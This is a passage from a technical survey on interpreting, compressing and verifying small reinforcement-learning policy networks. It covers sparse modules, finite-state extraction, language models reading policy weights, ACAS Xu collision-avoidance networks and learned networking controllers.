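The result supports making networks sparse, but not making them small. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser produced smaller circuits but a less capable model. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, making the model larger produced smaller circuits and a more capable model. A larger model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. A policy network built this way might be easier to read but harder for a case-splitting verifier to check.

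The researchers also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should fail to detect nesting in long lists. It did, even when they tested the whole model instead of the extracted circuit.

The researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. To explain an existing dense model, the researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with connections that translate between the two models' internal activity. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the dense model's output as expected, but they describe these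 results as preliminary.

### Sparse modules in small policies

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied a similar idea to reinforcement-learning policies in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. Their agents moved around small two- or three-dimensional grids to reach a goal or the correct key. In two of the three tasks, they also had to avoid moving obstacles. The policies had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and received the coordinates of objects relative to the agent.

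The researchers gave every neuron a position on an imaginary plane and penalised long connections. In simplified form, a weight w between neurons a distance d apart costs

ln(1 + d × |w|)

The logarithm makes the penalty smaller for a few large weights than for many small ones with the same sum. At a distance of 1, two weights of 1 together add 1.39 to the penalty, while a single weight of 2 adds 1.10. During training, the algorithm also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this shortened important connections. After training with PPO, the researchers deleted the weakest weights and neurons and trained the policy further without the penalty.

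The networks separated into modules, groups of neurons that each controlled movement along one axis. The table shows the policies at the penalty strength where modules first appeared.

| Task | Parameters removed | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, two dimensions | 90.5% | 11.4% |
| Avoid obstacles, three dimensions | 96.5% | 12.5% |
| Go to the correct key | 89% | 0.8% |

To check the modules' roles, Soligo and colleagues set every parameter in one module to −50, which was meant to disable it. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional task. In the key task, disabling another module cut up and down moves by 95%. The separation was less clean in a network trained with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%.

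These interventions are stronger evidence than a tidy diagram because they show that each module affects the behaviour attributed to it. However, the tasks suit the method because their inputs are already separate coordinates and their actions are moves along separate axes, which makes a division by axis easy to learn. A walking robot has to coordinate all its joints at once, so its policy may not divide as easily. Soligo and colleagues did not test whether people understood the sparse policies better.

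They suggest that engineers could verify each module separately. Each query would then have fewer unstable ReLUs, but this approach works directly only for properties of a single module's scores. Choosing between moving up and moving left requires comparing scores from two modules, and separate bounds may be too loose to show which score is higher, as with the split networks in MAGNets.

The same training method produced a sparse, single-module policy for Pong. A diagram of its weights showed strong connections from the opponent's position. In this version of the game, the opponent follows the ball, so its position indicates where the ball is. A policy that relies on the opponent's position could fail against an opponent that moves differently, a weakness other researchers had already observed in Pong agents. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the inputs and retrained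 the policy, which then performed only slightly worse.

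## Case studies of reading a small policy network

Soligo and colleagues could read their Pong policy from a diagram of its weights. A policy with memory is harder to read this way, because its action also depends on a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. Training determines what these numbers represent, and nobody chooses their meaning beforehand.

### Turning memory into a finite-state machine

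Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, replaced this continuous memory with a limited set of distinct states. Their policies extract features from each screen image, update the memory from those features and the previous memory, and choose an action from the memory. The conversion has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its features and memory at every step.
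2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the memory. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input. Here each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1, which makes it a quantised bottleneck.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that features and memory have to pass through the codes. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
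4. Run the new network and list every memory code and feature code that occurs, and which memory code follows which.
5. Merge the states that a standard algorithm finds interchangeable.

The result is a Moore machine, a table that lists one action for each state and the next state for each observation symbol. A memory code with 64 units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the Pong policy used only 373 of them, and merging reduced these to three.

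Koul and colleagues first tried the method on small problems where they knew the correct machine, and recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 set-ups. They then applied the method to six Atari games. For each game, the table shows the best-scoring of four machines, or the smallest of those that tied for the best score.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Observation symbols after |
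|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

In Pong, the machine has one state per action, and each of the ten symbols always leads to the same state, whatever the previous state was. It therefore acts only on the current screen, without using memory. The Freeway machine always moves up. In Bowling, the machine plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, whatever is on the screen. Koul and colleagues had not noticed this from watching the policy play.

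The lower scores came from rare situations. In Breakout, the player must press "fire" after clearing the first board. The machine never did, so the game timed out.

The Pong table is tiny, but it doesn't show what the ten symbols mean. As with trees fitted to a convolutional network's features, both a reader and a verifier must still analyze the network that produces the symbols. The table is more useful to a verifier if the observations are already simple. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the method to extract finite-state controllers for verification.

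### What the smallest machine hides

Two of the same researchers later found that these minimal machines were hard to gain insight from, because merging preserves a policy's actions without regard to what its states mean. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) shows four quite different Pong screens that all lead into one state of the minimal machine.

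They went back to the unmerged machine and simplified only the drawing. For example, they drew a run of states with no alternatives as a single arrow and combined parallel arrows between two states into one. This left the decision points, the states where the observation affects what happens next.

A Pong machine with nearly 400 states had only one decision point, which the game reached once per round and which led to three possible loops of actions. To see what determined the choice, Danesh and colleagues compared two screens that led to different loops and calculated which pixels accounted for the difference. The ball and the tips of the paddles stood out. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate routine for each, although the highlighted pixels could suggest that it was choosing a shot. After the researchers removed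 all but one of the loops, the machine still scored 21.

This test, called functional pruning, removes the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and keeps each cut if the score doesn't drop. In all seven Atari games tested, pruning eliminated every decision point. The pruned machines played a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen and scored as well as before.

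This seems to contradict the earlier account of Pong, in which the policy used the screen and no memory. Both descriptions can fit because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same actions always produce the same screens, so the current screen and the number of steps played carry almost the same information. The minimal machine shows only one of the two descriptions, and the recorded games can't show which would hold if the ball started somewhere new.

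Danesh and colleagues also studied three control tasks with random starting states. The table gives the number of states in three versions of the same policy, followed by the return.

| Task | Unmerged machine | After functional pruning | Minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7; 500 | 4; 500 | 3; 500 |
| Acrobot | 12; −77.1 | 4; −80.7 | 3; −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389; 204.9 | 1,321; 197.3 | 19; 147 |

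Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that must swing its tip up to a given height. The four-state machine mostly alternates between two states, one for each direction of torque, and switches when the links cannot rise any further. The researchers could explain this in a few sentences. The minimal machine has one fewer state, but it has 11 observation symbols instead of three, and every state leads to every other. After several attempts, the researchers still could not describe how it worked. They did not test whether other readers could understand the machines.

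In Lunar Lander, the minimal machine is short enough to print but no longer lands well, even though merging should not change behaviour. This is probably because the table contains only the transitions seen in recorded runs, so the merging algorithm can fill in the missing ones arbitrarily, and new random starts then reach them. The 1,321-state machine kept most of the return, but its 230 decision points are too many for a concise description.

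### Giving the weights to a language model

In a blog post of 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi and colleagues at MIT printed the weights of small networks as text and gave them to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises the results. Without tools or a list of candidates, Astra correctly named the games that four policies had learned to play (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway). It also repaired a policy that made a simulated car drive into a ramp and stall. In a single reply, it changed 3.5% of the policy's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

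The game policies were unusually easy to recognise. Their input was a 10 by 10 grid with separate channels for the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, which were labelled in the prompt. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Astra and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and both named the game in 12 of 12 attempts. But a person can do much the same by plotting the size of the weights that leave each grid cell. Breakout's paddle shows up along the bottom row, and Pac-Man's maze is visible. The plot shows where objects appeared during training, because an input that is always zero has no effect on the weights attached to it, and they keep their small initial values.

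Goworek and colleagues then trained policies on three games outside the original test. Astra recovered the layout each time but usually missed the rules:

- In Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Astra named the game in all three attempts, but wrote that the agent collects moles by stepping on them.
- In a reversed Space Invaders, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its shots. Astra called it Frogger three times and never worked out that the ship fires the hazards.
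- In a shooting game, the agent can't leave the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets. One attempt in three inferred this from the strong weights on two actions that could not be moving the agent.

One of Astra's answers revealed something about a particular policy rather than its game. An early Whac-A-Mole policy, stopped after ten million steps, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra listed exactly those six. An inspector would want to know about this gap, but would also need to know which action hits the mole, which Astra got wrong.

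### A replication with harder inputs

Kundu trained new policies and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5. The Atari policies read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of a grid, so their weights don't form a picture. Each policy has two 64-neuron hidden layers, 18 outputs, and a total of 13,586 weights and biases. Claude had no tools or list of candidates, and it was allowed to answer that a network was untrained. The reordered copies in the table are explained below.

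| Game | Correct | Correct on reordered copy | Main clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | recalled memory addresses |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | raised bias on every "up" action |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | recalled memory addresses |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | none that fitted |

Claude recognised three of the four games, with 14 correct answers in 20 attempts. In Pong and Breakout, it found the few bytes with unusually large weights, and Kundu's own calculations confirmed that these were the right ones. It then matched them to published lists of what each byte stores, but this step relied on its memory of the lists rather than on reading the weights. In Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but remembered no list that matched them.

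The results were worse on policies for CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and Lunar Lander. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that all four networks had the same shape, which was meant to keep the shape from revealing the task. That shape, eight inputs and four actions, happened to be Lunar Lander's, and Claude answered "Lunar Lander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu tried again with ten inputs and five actions, the shape of a little-known multi-agent task, and Claude named that task in 21 of 28 attempts. In total, 47 of 56 answers matched the shape of the network.

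The weights did contain better evidence, because an unused input's weights never receive a training signal and so keep the pattern of their random initial values. In the second version, Claude was right in all seven answers that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in all 21 that did not. Claude's stated confidence helped identify wrong answers on Atari, where it averaged 0.71 for right answers and 0.23 for wrong ones. In the first version of the control test, however, it was about 0.82 even when Claude was wrong.

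Kundu fixed the grading rules before each experiment and used two kinds of control network. The first was an untrained network, to check whether Claude would name a task when there was nothing to find. Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained, including those in Kundu's tests on other kinds of network. The second was a copy of a trained policy with its hidden neurons reordered. If each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the policy computes the same function, so a sound reading should not change. This control is weak because reordering doesn't change the overall size of each input's weights, and Claude relied mostly on that size.

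In a more destructive control, Goworek and colleagues shuffled the individual weights within each matrix, which keeps the network's shape and weight values but scrambles what it computes. Both language models then did no better than chance, so neither the network's shape nor its typical weight size could explain their earlier success.

### Repairs that replace the policy

For the repair test, Kundu trained two policies with faulty rewards. The MountainCar policy always pushed right and never reached the hilltop. The Lunar Lander policy hovered until time ran out. Claude received each policy's weights, the simulator's source code and one recorded episode. It had one reply to diagnose the fault and edit the weights. Kundu ran each edited policy for 1,024 episodes.

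| | MountainCar | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Success before | 0% | 0% |
| Success after best edit | 100% | 85.6% |
| Median of five edits | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| Weights changed in best edit | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Well-known hand-written rule | 100% | 80.3% |

Claude's diagnoses were correct. It found that the MountainCar policy's output layer always favoured "right" and explained why that strategy fails. It also found that the lander held its vertical speed at zero and hardly responded to its height.

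Most of the edits, however, did not correct what the policies had learned. In MountainCar, Claude turned one hidden neuron into a detector for the direction of travel:

h = tanh(1000v)

At velocities of 0.003 and −0.003, h is 0.995 and −0.995 respectively. A second neuron amplifies this signal tenfold and passes it to the outputs, which favour pushing in the direction of motion. Four of the five edits disconnected the other 63 neurons in the last hidden layer. For Lunar Lander, Claude rebuilt from memory a hand-written controller that comes with the simulator, and disconnected the trained neurons. Kundu calls these edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". The original car repair was more selective, because its added path switched off once the car had cleared the ramp and left the trained network to drive. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, also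 concludes that language models still lack the precision for targeted fixes.

The new MountainCar policy is easy to read because it amounts to one comparison, but it could still be awkward to verify as a network. Near zero velocity, the input to its second neuron changes by 10,000 for each unit of velocity, and verifiers such as ReachNN* slow down as a network gets steeper. An engineer would do better to write out the rule and verify that. The check would be worthwhile because the policies produced by the four edits that disconnected the old neurons all send the car left first when it starts from rest, and in one of the 1,024 episodes it hit the left wall and ran out of time.

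### When the right answer comes from memory

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) examined how much of a correct reading can come from prior knowledge. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names. For two networks trained on the well-known CIFAR-10 photographs, Claude named the dataset with at least 90% confidence. But it gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It also described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a network trained on CIFAR-10's animal photographs.

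Ahmed then changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs. The standard order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest. Ahmed moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the accuracy unchanged. Claude still found that these four outputs belonged together, so it had read real structure from the weights. But it named them according to the standard order, so it called output 2 "bird" although it was now "airplane". When Ahmed shuffled the weights until the network was useless, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

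Most of these tests were single runs on classifiers rather than policies, and Ahmed says they do not refute the results with Astra. They do suggest a useful check for policies, in which an engineer swaps the "left" and "right" outputs of a MountainCar network before showing it to a reader. A reader who assumes the usual order would then either describe a car that pushes against its own motion or describe the correct strategy but mislabel the two outputs.

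### Whether being small made them readable

None of these language-model studies gave the reader both a large policy and a distilled or pruned copy of it. The closest comparison is among Danesh and colleagues' finite-state machines, where the smallest version of the Acrobot policy was the hardest to describe.

A network's size does affect how much text a language model has to read. In the most compact format Kundu used, each weight took about 2.6 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. At that rate, the Atari teacher that Rusu and colleagues distilled would need about 4.5 million tokens and their smallest student about 160,000, so compression can determine whether a policy fits into a prompt.

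The most complete reading was of a Breakout policy whose weights Astra wrote directly from the game's rules and source code, without using an optimiser. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer were used. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude, separately, to translate the network into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two of the six neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there, regardless of the bricks.

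A policy trained by reinforcement learning for the same game used nearly all its weights, most of them small. Pruning could make such a policy as sparse as Astra's, but the remaining weights might not follow a plan that a reader could recover. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) likewise describes language-model-written networks as programs in network form, and reports that a single PPO update destroyed most of one such network's ability to play.

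## Compressed controllers for aircraft and computer networks

The best-known policy that researchers have both compressed and verified belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers produced it by dynamic programming, not deep reinforcement learning. They modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and calculated the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow. Neural networks were then trained to reproduce the resulting table of scores.

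### From a table to 45 networks

The table describes an encounter by seven quantities: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each of 120 million states, it scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. This gives 600 million scores. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes and that a version downsampled by a factor of 180 still needed over 2 GB.

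The table was too large for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) considered anything under about 120 MB small enough. The two papers compare several ways to reach that size. One of them, "folding", stores similar parts of the table only once.

| Form of the policy | Size | States where the best advisory changes |
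|---|---|---|
| Thinned table | over 2 GB | – |
| Folded table, least loss | 813 MB | 0.3% |
| Folded table, most loss | 173 MB | 11.6% |
| Decision trees | up to 100 MB | over 6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2% |

The network was about 1,000 times smaller than the table. Squared error would have caused the same trouble with near-ties as it did for the Atari students, so Julian and colleagues used an asymmetric loss, with an extra penalty whenever an error made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. In states where the table advised a turn, the network trained with this loss gave the same advisory 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% under squared error.

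The single network had about 600,000 parameters and took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues first tried pruning it, removing 2% of the connections at a time and retraining. By the time 60% were gone, the error rate had doubled, and the network still had too many connections to match the table's speed. They concluded that this network was dense compared with image classifiers, which can often lose 90% of their connections.

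They then split the problem by training a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of time to loss of separation (nine values) and previous advisory (five values). Each network had six hidden layers of 45 neurons and about 11,000 parameters. The total storage hardly changed, but only one network has to run at a time, so producing an advisory took slightly less time than with the table.

The split also makes verification easier. A single network of 600,000 parameters with six equal hidden layers would have about 2,000 ReLUs, whereas each small network has 270, or 300 in the version that researchers later verified. A rule that must hold in every situation requires 45 separate checks, but each check is far smaller.

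The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise and counted near mid-air collisions and reversals (changes in the direction of the advised turn).

| Policy | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| Penalty moved out of the networks | 1.56 | 4.4% |
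| Trained with later adjustments in view | 1.45 | 3.1% |

Much of the trouble came from a large penalty that the table subtracted from the score for "clear of conflict" whenever the two aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other after an earlier turn advisory. The scores dropped sharply at the edge of that region, and because a network is continuous, it could not reproduce the drop without distorting scores elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to subtract it from the network's output. They also trained the networks to allow for other adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight.

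These changes brought the collision rate back to the table's level, but they complicate verification. If other code alters the scores after the network runs, a proof about the network alone does not establish which advisory the aircraft receives. The same is true with several intruders, because the system scores each intruder separately and then combines the scores.

### Rules for single decisions

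Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for the networks and checked them with Reluplex in 2017. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. Six of the rules show the range of difficulty:

| Rule | Networks | Result | Reluplex's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | held on 41, unfinished on 4 | 2.7 hours each |
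| Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held | 11 minutes each |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | held | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

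The violation in the last row was a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table there. Simulations had already suggested this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. In another case, the counterexamples revealed a mistake in the rule rather than the policy. The rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 of the 36 networks tested broke it. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

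These checks now take seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools tested on the same ten rules, with the first four applied to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved every query, including those that Reluplex had left unfinished. The rules held in 139 cases and failed in 47. On the first rule in the table, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per network, compared with an average of 2.7 hours for Reluplex. Part of the speedup comes from graphics processors, which Reluplex did not use.

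A network's size therefore no longer limits this kind of check on ACAS Xu. Size alone can matter little, as another set of queries in the competition shows. The set mixes original networks, drawn from ACAS Xu and three groups of image classifiers, with versions rewritten by Relusplitter, a program that adds unstable ReLUs without changing the function a network computes. PyRAT, which had solved every ordinary ACAS Xu query, solved only 94 of the 120 queries in this set, though two other tools solved them all.

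The tools also make mistakes. Three of the 13 lost points on the ordinary ACAS Xu queries for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. When a tool reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it, but users have to trust a report that a rule holds. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

### Whether the aircraft stay apart

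A policy could obey all ten rules and still steer two aircraft into each other, because each rule covers only a single decision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. To make the task easy for the system, they assumed that sensors are perfect, the aircraft turns as soon as it receives an advisory, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

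Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions, meaning states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into small cells. A coarse division by position, speed and heading gives about 1.27 million.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under a given advisory.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network at each grid point. Discard the points where it would have given a different advisory.
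4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no path leads to that collision. If a path reaches back to where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, about 60,760 feet apart, the system can fail.

The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs to the grid before it runs the network. When the method finds a path to a collision, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappears, they make the grid finer and try again.

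They usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder coming up from behind, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the intruder was fast and the aircraft slow, so even turning as soon as the two came within range was too late. The networks may not have caused every collision, since the original table might have failed in the same encounters.

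Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe only when the aircraft's own speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, out of a permitted range of 100 to 1,200. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They found a collision using the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below the restricted range.

Random simulation would probably have missed it. In 150 million simulated encounters with changing altitude, no collision occurred when the aircraft's own speed exceeded 343 feet per second. Even at constant altitude, where collisions were more common, batches of 1.5 million simulations found an average of only 17 collisions each.

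The size of the networks hardly matters to this method, because it only runs them without analysing their neurons. It does rely on the number of inputs being small, which keeps the grid manageable. An earlier study analysed the networks of HorizontalCAS, a similar but simpler system with half as many neurons per layer. With both speeds fixed, the analysis took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the same two speeds in 61 seconds. However, the earlier method could allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran's method leaves out.

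A verifier for single decisions can also contribute to a closed-loop proof if an engineer supplies a safety certificate, a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier then has to show that the marked states form an invariant set, which the system cannot leave once inside, and that none of them breaks a safety limit. The 2026 competition included 12 such queries, each combining the policy, certificate and equations of motion into a single network. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved all 12. However, the queries came from tasks with only two to six state variables, and someone first has to find a certificate that works.

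### What flew and what researchers only studied

ACAS Xu flew successfully in 2014 on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana, two years before the first compression paper. The evidence for the networks therefore comes from simulation and analysis, not from that flight. In one simulation by Julian and colleagues, the networks controlled ten aircraft for 80 seconds, and no two came closer than 5,564 feet.

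They also called the use of neural networks in certified, safety-critical avionics "unprecedented". *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* argues that such networks cannot be certified unless exhaustive verification shows they are safe. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) later proposed the closed-loop problem as a benchmark.

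### Learned controllers in computer networks

In computer networks, the original policies do come from deep reinforcement learning. Pensieve sets the quality of each few-second chunk of streamed video based on the recent download speed and how much video is already stored. Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data over a congested connection. DeepRM and AuTO schedule jobs and data flows in data centres. Operators are reluctant to rely on policies they cannot inspect, and the devices that would run them often have little spare time or memory.

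*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents Metis, which turns such policies into readable forms. For controllers that make local decisions, such as Pensieve and AuTO, Metis builds decision trees much as VIPER does and then prunes them. For systems that plan routes across a whole network, where a tree would be unwieldy, it identifies the connections that matter most to the result.

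The trees performed almost as well as the original networks and made decisions much faster. They also helped the researchers find faults in the original design. Pensieve hardly ever chose two of its six video qualities, even when one of them would have suited the connection. The tree also showed that the policy relied heavily on its previous choice of quality. The researchers changed the network's structure to give that input a more direct path to the output, and the retrained policy, still a neural network, performed better.

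In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues checked learned policies for video streaming, resource management and congestion control without compressing them. They used a verifier to look for violations of stated requirements, such as that a sender should not keep its rate low forever when the connection is in excellent condition. They found situations in which the policies behaved badly.

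A requirement that must hold forever covers many decisions. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues checked runs of limited length by linking one copy of the network per step, the same approach that required so much computation when Bassan and colleagues used it for explanations. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Amir, Schapira and Katz added proofs by induction, which can cover runs of any length without a copy for every step.

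This was possible without compression because the policies were already small. Aurora has 30 inputs and two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons. Its inputs are measurements with a clear meaning, such as delay and loss, so an engineer can write requirements in terms of them. ACAS Xu was tractable for the same two reasons, since each of its networks has five inputs and its rules are about distance and direction.

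An aircraft controller's environment is easier to model than a network controller's. Two aircraft follow simple equations of motion, and a separation of less than 500 feet is a failure by definition. Nobody can write equations for all the other traffic on the internet, so a verifier has to allow for a wide range of possible measurements at each step. It may then return a counterexample that no real connection would produce.

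None of these aircraft and network studies reports a policy that engineers trained by reinforcement learning, compressed, verified and put into service. The ACAS Xu networks were compressed and verified, but not trained by reinforcement learning. Metis compressed learned policies but did not verify them, while Kazak and colleagues verified uncompressed ones. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues still describe the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to using learned policies where safety is critical.
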